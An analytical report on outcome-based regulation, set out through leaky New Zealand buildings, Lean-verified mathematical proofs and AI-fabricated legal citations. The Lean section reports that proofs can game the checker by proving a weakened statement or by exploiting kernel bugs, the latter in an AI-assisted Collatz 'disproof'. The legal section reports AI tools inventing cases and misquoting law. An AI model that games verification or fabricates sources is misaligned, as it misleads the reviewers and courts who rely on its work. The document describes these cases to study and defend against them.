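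The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to issue certificates to developers, and councils had to accept the private certificates. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, adds that the Act did not require inspections during construction. It left owners responsible for choosing a certifier and gave them no specific legal protection against defects.

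From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand, with balconies, no eaves and a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Builders commonly fixed the skin to a timber frame without leaving a cavity for drainage, and from 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and much of its heavy rain comes with strong wind. Water entered through cracks and joints, could not drain away, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings built since 1992 had the problem. Using a consensus figure of 42,000, it put the cost of repairs, including legal and other expenses, at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

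The standard was too vague to enforce. May cites an official inquiry, the Hunn report, which found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and said little about keeping out moisture. There were also no approved methods for making a building weathertight. Any laboratory could test an engine against the diesel limit, but a council officer looking at a new kind of cladding had nothing definite to compare it with. Many private certifiers were poorly trained, and some councils avoided being strict because they wanted development. Developers exploited this by building where the council was lenient or going to a private certifier. May calls the result a race to the bottom.

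The damage also took years to become obvious, and by then owners could not recover money from many of the people responsible. Several large building firms in Auckland went into receivership because of the repair bills they expected. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance. Under New Zealand law, a negligent party that can still pay must also cover the shares of those that cannot. Councils can always raise local taxes, so they were often the "last person standing", as Layton puts it. The national government eventually offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs if the council paid another quarter and the owner agreed not to sue either of them.

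In the earlier illustration, q was probably high in the end, since a rotting house is hard to overlook. But councils and taxpayers often bore the penalty instead of the builders who had saved money by leaving out the cavity. Responsibility was unclear even among those still in business. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the job of the authority that approved the work.

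### Is the case for outcome rules only theoretical?

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the reasons for preferring outcome rules remain "largely theoretical and conjectural". Part of the trouble, in Coglianese's view, is that researchers have treated outcome rules as one thing, when they differ in how specific the required outcome is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, how anyone determines performance, and who has to prove compliance. In the two cases here, the diesel limit was precise but regulators measured it in artificial conditions, while the building code was so loose that approvers could hardly measure anything.

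In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his summary of the article for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese also warns of "tunnel vision", in which a rule achieves its stated goal but undermines another. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to use the containers.

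Coglianese admits that any kind of rule can lead to gaming, fraud and tunnel vision, but thinks outcome rules may make some of these problems more likely. The evidence is a collection of failures, with no count of how often process rules fail in similar circumstances. These failures are a good reason not to assume that outcome rules are superior, but they are much weaker evidence that outcome rules are worse.

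May's study notes that similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Vancouver, for example, suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code. Management rules have failed as well. American meat inspectors took no action against a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

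Layton goes further and suggests that New Zealand's change might have brought a net benefit. The NZ$11.3 billion is the cost of repairs, so a fair assessment would exclude leaks that would have happened anyway and count whatever the new freedom saved. Layton does not claim to have shown a net benefit, only that one is not inconceivable.

The official inquiries blamed the way New Zealand had run its system and endorsed outcome rules in principle. Its 2004 replacement was still performance-based, but more conservative. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the episode, offers a plausible explanation for the earlier system's failure. Under the old prescriptive standards, building technology changed in small steps, and the industry learned from each mistake before it spread. The performance-based code that followed permitted much larger changes but created no substitute for that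 gradual learning. One of the study's proposals is to treat novel technologies explicitly as experiments.

Better tests can fix some of these failures. Random or unannounced testing helps when firms prepare for a known test, and road testing helps when the laboratory leaves out conditions that matter. Neither would have helped New Zealand much in the 1990s, because regulators first had to decide what counted as a watertight wall. Delayed testing can catch slow damage, but only if someone who can still pay is responsible when the result arrives. American carmakers could usually still be held responsible, while many of Auckland's builders could not. A regulator could require a bond or long-term insurance at the start, but insurers need to be able to judge the risk, and New Zealand's insurers withdrew from the market once they saw how large it was.

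## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof written in a formal language avoids the measurement problems of the diesel tests and New Zealand's building code. The rules of logic are settled, and software can check every step against them instead of checking a sample.

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary prose, which is much harder to verify than a proof a computer can check. Prose proofs leave out steps that specialists can fill in, so only a specialist can tell whether the missing steps are sound. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to establish whether proofs of this kind are correct without expert review.

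### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer normally does the checking. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

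The author writes the statement in Lean, for example that the sum of two even integers is even. Every term needs an exact definition, but authors can often use existing ones from Lean's shared library, mathlib, which contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. The author then writes the proof. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even. Lean turns this into a complete proof with every inference spelt out and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. If the author writes 2(a − b) by mistake, the two sides don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

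Only Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has to be trustworthy. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, points out that this suits AI, because the kernel can check proofs from an untrusted source. Proofs by a famous mathematician, an amateur and a language model all face the same test. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems uses a pure outcome rule, since a solution only has to be correct and pass the automatic checks, even if it is unreadable.

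Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of translating proofs into a form a computer can check. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

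Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of mathlib. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes how its author ran out of memory trying to check the code and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But this checking doesn't use up the time of the few people who could referee the proof.

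### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

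None of the three had Lean code, as Xena notes. A checker catches errors like a wrong sign, because the faulty step would not follow from the one before. But the episode is weak statistical evidence that formalised results are more reliable, because about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, and a single random error would more likely than not have been in one of those. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formalised results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI had warned readers that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

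OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, Retraction Watch reports. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and fixing an obsolete citation. A checker would have caught a broken proof, but it doesn't cover a paper's prose or references.

### When the formal statement is weaker than the claim

An outcome rule for mathematics might be that a journal accepts a theorem if Lean verifies its proof. The simplest way to get around this rule is to prove a statement slightly different from the one claimed. Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author intended.

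Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean makes the same claim for all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

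A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because a proof does exist. Fermat proved the case n = 4, which implies the theorem for every multiple of 4. A formal statement restricted to those exponents would have a fairly easy proof, and the kernel would accept it. The restriction could sit inside a definition in another file, where few readers would look. Similarly, if a definition describes objects that cannot exist, any claim about all such objects is trivially true.

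Lean code often does not match the written claim, even when nobody is cheating. Xena counts about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper's headline result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of 26 Lean files that support claims on the site. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

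The remedy is for a person to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, and to leave the proof to the machine. If all the definitions come from mathlib, whose contents human experts check carefully, this may mean reading a few lines. Some statements need far more. Xena cites a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. A human needs to read only the 5,600 or so lines (about 2%) that contain the relevant definitions, but the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the crucial definitions. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably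 leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A successful proof would not be reassuring if the likely mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

A program called comparator helps enforce the division of labour. Someone writes a "challenge file" that contains only the statement, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement without extra assumptions. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argued that challenge files should import nothing outside mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target. Whoever writes the proof then cannot weaken the statement unnoticed, provided someone competent wrote or read the challenge file.

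This leaves a small process rule inside the outcome rule, much as the ban on defeat devices did for diesel engines. Someone could pretend to comply by approving a statement without reading it. But the statement is public, so anyone can read it later, which makes pretending to have read it riskier than pretending to have checked a confidential document.

### Bugs in the checker

Another way to game the measure is to exploit an error in the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official Lean kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda both accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof relied on an error in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a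 contradiction, from which anything would follow. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

The kernel and nanoda had different bugs, and the Collatz disproof got past both checkers. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot exclude that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. The nanoda developers had already fixed that bug, and the disproof passed only because Kumar's repository used a week-old version of nanoda.

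In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is pessimistic about independent checkers, knowing of no case in which one has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Paulson compares relying on one to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two separate bugs, so independent checking still works if users keep the software up to date. Paulson is right about past cases, but an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected this proof.

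The manual now classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially "malicious", which means that users should check them as if the author were trying to deceive them. This precaution is sensible even if the model has no bad intentions, because a system that tries many proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts will tend to find the kernel's mistakes.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of the four under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is logically consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that this kernel checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. Running several checkers therefore adds very little time to verification, and an error goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

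The Collatz case also came to light quickly because the result was sensational. A false proof of an obscure lemma could have gone unnoticed for longer, although anyone can recheck old proofs with a corrected kernel.

### Novelty, credit and understanding

A correct proof may repeat a theorem proved decades ago or use another mathematician's idea without credit. A proof checker cannot detect either problem, because it does not compare the proof with earlier work.

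A proof can pass a computer's check without any human understanding it. Before AI, someone who had found a proof nearly always understood it, so mathematicians had little reason to reward understanding separately. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says that its real product is human understanding. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh warned in Quanta's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI could deprive mathematicians of their direct experience of understanding.

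Others think formal proof helps people collaborate. Nobody can personally verify every result they use. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says that Lean lets mathematicians work with people they have never met. Both views can be right, because a checked lemma is safe to use whether or not anyone can explain it.

The multitask model from the section on verification costs suggests that if universities reward the number of checked theorems, which is easy to measure, people will put less effort into exposition, which is harder to measure. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October seem to have had a similar concern. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and that formal proof supplement existing practice.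 Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), though enthusiastic about formalisation, fear in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

### Rules for AI-assisted mathematics

The most detailed guidance comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine academics who advise AI companies without pay. They formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. Companies are not required to follow its recommendations.

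AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on over 600 replies to a survey, separates two situations. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. The traditional norm is that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. For results that nobody yet understands, the group makes requests of the company that produced them, including these:

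| Request to the AI company | Kind of rule | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Formalise the proof as far as possible, with a challenge file | Outcome rule | Correctness |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas | Process rule | Credit |
| Write the proof in the style of a normal paper | Outcome rule, loosely defined | Understanding |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost | Disclosure rule | A record of how the result arose |
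| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosure rule | A fair picture of what AI can do |

Only the first request is mainly about correctness. The group also asks companies to help fund the work of understanding their results, with independent non-profit institutions choosing what to support. It would prefer that companies not test advanced problems on private models at all.

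OpenAI's October release, a week later, partly met these requests. Many manuscripts had Lean code, and the accompanying notes warned that the results were at different stages of verification. But OpenAI published the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, whereas AGMAI had asked for scholarly repositories that no AI company controls.

Other bodies have mostly stated principles. The preprint server arXiv announced in 2023 that authors should report significant use of text-generating AI and remain responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it. The American Mathematical Society's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community* describes a group whose remit includes AI in publications but contains no rule for authors. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by a group of mathematicians, affirms that mathematicians may choose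 whether and how to use AI, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). It also warns against announcing results by press release before anyone has rigorously checked them, as Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports.

Once a computer has checked a proof and a competent person has read the theorem's statement, a ban on AI would do almost nothing more to ensure that the theorem is correct. The case for disclosure in mathematics therefore rests mostly on credit and on whether authors understand their proofs. Mathematicians can easily hide that a model found a proof, because a referee will find no faulty step in it. A seminar may be the best available test of understanding, because an author who does not understand the argument will struggle to answer an expert's questions.

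## Fabricated citations in court filings

Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case cited in a brief exists, because the citation names the case, the court and the year. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have nevertheless cited invented cases in court filings around the world since ChatGPT appeared.

The first notorious case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which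 ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He imposed the penalty partly because he found that they had acted in bad faith after the airline's lawyers raised the problem.

### Existence, quotation and support

The easiest check is whether the cited case exists. Software can do this for every citation in a brief, and Charlotin has built an automated checker that does so. Checking a quotation requires searching the opinion for the quoted words. Software can do that too if it has the full text, although it must allow for legitimate changes such as omissions marked with an ellipsis.

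Checking whether a case supports the argument takes much more work than checking whether it exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a real case that passes a search in KeyCite, a commercial citation checker, and concerns a related area of law, but does not stand for the point the lawyer cites it for. To notice this, a reader has to separate what the court decided from its passing remarks and compare the decision with the brief. Competent lawyers may disagree about whether the case supports the point, so the answer is partly a matter of opinion.

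A single filing often contains several kinds of citation error. In 2025 a federal court in Colorado sanctioned two lawyers for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, some of which misquoted cases or misstated what the courts had held (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations*, 2025). Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) notes that by February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit thought the problem now often involved false quotations or false statements of law.

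Better tools probably contribute to this change. Many legal research products search a database before answering, which gives them real cases to cite. But they can still misstate those cases or invent others. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such products at 17% to 33%. Current products may do better, but any remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot than an invented case.

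### Did the number of cases fall in 2026?

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools and, according to Henderson, also to greater awareness of hallucinations.

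The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the cases date from before 2026. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that the database held only 719 cases in January 2026. Charlotin must therefore have added at least 225 older decisions since then, an increase of about 31%. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow similarly. The third quarter's count would need to grow by 23% to match the first quarter's present figure, which is possible, though the first quarter's may grow a little too. The fourth quarter was barely half over when Robert's article appeared, so its low figure means very little.

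Other counts do not show a fall. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October and counted 207 American entries involving lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to that date. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Both counts are cumulative and depend on when someone finds each decision.

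The rapid growth of 2025 appears to have stopped, but a decline is not yet established. Even a level count would fit Charlotin's explanation if lawyers are using AI more, because there would be fewer errors per AI-assisted filing. But it would also fit a shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones, which judges and opponents are less likely to notice.

The error rate can't be calculated from the database, because it includes only decisions in which a court discussed AI in more than a passing reference, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compares an earlier count with roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. That denominator includes many cases in which nobody used AI or cited any precedent. Charlotin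 does not think the numbers are large, "all things considered".

### What the rules require

Courts have written new rules partly because they disagree about whether the old ones are enough. The table classifies the main American examples.

| Rule | What it demands | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | A reasonable inquiry before signing | Process rule, normally enforced after a bad outcome |
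| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | Checking suited to the tool and the task, and firm policies on AI | Process rule, with a management rule for firms |
| Judge Starr's order (2023) | A certificate that AI will draft nothing or that a human will check what it drafts | Process rule with certification |
| Florida (2026) | A signature that vouches that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Outcome rule, added to existing duties about process |
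| Connecticut (2026) | Independent verification of citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces | Process rule |
| New York guidance (October 2026) | Verification, without disclosure of AI use | Process rule |
| Tenth Circuit (from January 2027) | A certificate that a human has checked existence, quotations and support | Process rule with certification |

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and how much a lawyer must check depends on the software and the task, as Vaquill AI explains. This flexibility avoids unnecessary checks but gives lawyers no fixed procedure to follow, so a disciplinary body would have to decide afterwards whether a lawyer had checked enough.

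Judge Brantley Starr's order created the Texas form that requires a human to check AI text against print reporters or traditional databases. The form covers filings the lawyer has not written yet, so it works more like a promise than a statement about a particular brief. LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023) reports that by November 2023 at least 14 federal trial courts had adopted some kind of AI rule, many of them prompted by *Mata*.

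The Fifth Circuit proposed a version for appeals that year. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reproduces the text, which would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that they had reviewed all the text it generated, including citations and legal analysis. The court dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient.

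The Tenth Circuit proposed its own rule in September 2026. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing failures. The proposal drew only a few comments, and the court adopted the rule on 20 November. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, a person must confirm that every authority exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The court can punish the lawyer, the client or both, and make them pay the other side's legal costs.

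These rules also differ in what triggers them. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's applies to material that generative AI produces, and judges can end a case over a breach. Florida's applies to every authority, whatever its source. A lawyer who misremembers the name of a case breaks Florida's rule but not Connecticut's. From the judge's point of view there is little reason to treat the two errors differently, and a rule that does not mention AI gives nobody a reason to hide it. (Connecticut's rule also covers evidence, which raises different questions from legal citations.)

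### Does a certification add anything?

Clio's article takes the same view as the Fifth Circuit's critics, that lawyers need to follow the rules they already have. The argument for this view is that courts can already punish a false citation that comes to light, and a certificate does not reveal one that goes unnoticed. The only new offence under a certification rule is skipping the check but happening to file a brief with no errors, which nobody has a reason to investigate. The rule therefore adds almost no punishments in practice. To be worthwhile, it has to change what people do before they file or make the remaining cases easier to decide.

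The most plausible benefit of requiring a signature is that it warns lawyers about the risk. Looking up a case takes so little time that few people who understood the risk would skip it, and many of those caught probably just trusted the software. As in Shavell's insecticide example, a later penalty does little to deter people who don't know about the danger. This argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now. A judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A court could also give the warning without a signature, for example by printing it on the page where people upload documents.

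A certificate may make fault easier to prove. Under Rule 11 a court has to decide whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, and sometimes whether the lawyer acted in bad faith. When an error turns up, a lawyer who certified that a human verified every authority has either made a false statement or relied on a very poor check. But an invented case is already nearly conclusive evidence that nobody looked it up, so the certificate helps little with the most obvious errors. It also helps little when a real case fails to support the argument, because the lawyer can say that a human read it and came to a different view. The gain is probably largest for quotations, which can be checked definitively but where a lawyer could otherwise blame a copying slip. Florida's rule goes further on existence and accuracy, because a judge doesn't need to ask whether anyone checked.

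Some courts want to reach people without lawyers, who make up the largest group in the American data. Vaquill AI counted 885 entries for them and 587 for lawyers. A March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, summarised by the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that cases brought by people who represent themselves have increased since generative AI appeared and place a larger burden on federal trial courts. These people have no professional training and may never have heard of Rule 11, so a form that tells them what to check could be useful.

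Existing law does reach them, though. In December the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected a discrimination appeal by Moore, who represented herself, and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it. She had failed to verify eleven case citations, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*, a commentary on the decision. The court relied on its inherent power and an ordinary rule about the contents of briefs. The new certificate could even be unfair to someone in her position, because a layperson can confirm that a case exists but is not well placed to certify that it supports a legal argument.

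The final argument for the certification rule is that it spares opponents and judges the work of checking. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented cases waste the time and money of the other side and the court, AFP reports. A certificate spares them this work only if they can rely on it. If judges keep checking certified briefs, they save time only if the briefs contain fewer errors. If they stop checking, errors are less likely to be found, which weakens the existing penalties.

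The Eastern District of Texas provides a little evidence about whether such rules reduce errors. The court originally required only self-represented people to verify AI output. It extended the duty to everyone from December 2025 because it had seen more filings containing unverified AI output, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The original rule had not prevented the increase, but AI use was growing quickly and there might have been more errors without the rule. A better test would compare similar courts before and after one of them adopted a rule, and would count AI-assisted filings as well as errors.

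### Sanctions and deterrence

Penalties range from a reminder to temporary suspension from practice. Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries for lawyers. Of these, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The largest payment was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The payment figures include fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. Some of the other entries are warnings.

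At the 5% error rate in the earlier illustration, a $3,000 fine makes the $100 check worthwhile only if more than 83% of errors are discovered. If software can do the check for $2, that threshold falls to about 2%. Current fines should therefore be enough to make lawyers confirm that cases exist, provided they know about the risk, but they are a much weaker reason to reread every opinion.

Some lawyers also face professional consequences. When the Tenth Circuit imposed its $1,000 penalty in February 2026, it also sent its decision to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, where the lawyer was licensed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to file certifications for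 two years. This is less burdensome than a general certification rule because it applies only to people who have already failed to check. The order against Moore similarly requires her, if she files there again, to state under penalty of perjury whether she used AI.

Courts are inconsistent about sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute that divided a panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The majority merely reminded a lawyer to take care. The dissenting judge, who counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations, wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. Some lawyers think judges have become too severe. A writer on the legal news site Above the Law observes that before ChatGPT, misquotation seldom led anyone to mention Rule 11 and almost never led to a sanction. This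 is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it also weakens the claim that existing duties were already working, because those duties had mostly gone unenforced, at least for misquotation.

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline for the consequences, but their severity often depends on how the lawyer responds once it is found, including candour, delay, concealment and blaming others. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. A Colorado lawyer who discovered invented cases in his filing before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

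Leniency towards lawyers who confess encourages them to correct the record quickly, which saves everyone else work, but it also lowers the penalty that a careless lawyer can expect.

Sanctions do not deter everyone. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 who, after learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it would not happen again and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Two months later, Masnick's *ai hallucinations* (2026) described lawyers for an American campaign group against sexual exploitation whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. These cases give little indication of how many lawyers have started to check their citations, because no database records the lawyers whom the penalties deterred. Lawyer Ex Machina's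 *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal that American courts report all AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' central office. This would improve the count of sanctions but would not show how many errors they prevented.

### Signing without checking, and citing real cases wrongly

The simplest way to evade a certification rule is to sign without checking. A less blatant way is to delegate the check to someone who can confirm that the cases exist but cannot judge whether they support the argument. The Tenth Circuit rule calls for human verification, which a paralegal could do. Some would demand more, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates. A paralegal or software is probably as good as a lawyer at checking that cases exist and quotations are accurate, so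 requiring a lawyer makes sense mainly for judging whether the cases support the argument.

Rules that apply only to AI users also encourage lawyers to hide their AI use. Even in cases serious enough to enter the database, courts often don't know what software the lawyer used. The tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American lawyer cases. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 mention a product designed for lawyers. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal database company Westlaw. A judge who bans ChatGPT but allows legal research services therefore permits some of the tools that cause the problem. It is also becoming less clear what counts as a check against a "traditional legal database".

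An outcome rule that requires only that cited cases exist and quotations be accurate still lets lawyers cite real cases that do not support their argument. In *Couvrette* the court found that lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, and it called this a cover-up. A stricter rule on citations might encourage more of this, because software makes it easy to replace an invented case with a real one on a similar subject. In *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, the lawyers Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer want advocates to understand the facts and the law, but no citation checker can establish whether they do.

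Opposing lawyers, who gain by finding mistakes, are the main protection against misdescribed cases. In a New York mortgage dispute, the lender's lawyers spotted six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief on appeal. The borrower's side blamed citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in its reply, and the total reached 23, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Consultants' reports usually have no opposing reader to catch fabricated references. In court, this protection fails when the other side doesn't appear, cannot afford a lawyer or has used AI just as carelessly. Judges have the strongest reason to add checks in those disputes.

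Courts could also require lawyers and self-represented people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, as Shay Elbaum has proposed, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. This would help opponents who lack a database subscription, and it would make filers at least find the opinions. It would not be foolproof, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of fake opinions. But a copy is harder to fake than a signed certificate, because it can be compared with the records of the court that supposedly issued the opinion, while a judge has almost no way to tell whether the signer read the cases.

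## Open-source software: ban the tool, label it, or hold the contributor responsible

Open-source projects publish their code, and most let strangers propose changes. On GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request. The contributor copies the code, changes it and asks the project to adopt the result. Automated tests usually run on the new version. Then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change, asks questions, and merges or rejects it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, do much the same by email and call a proposed change a patch. Once a project merges a change, it has to maintain that code, often long after the contributor has lost interest.

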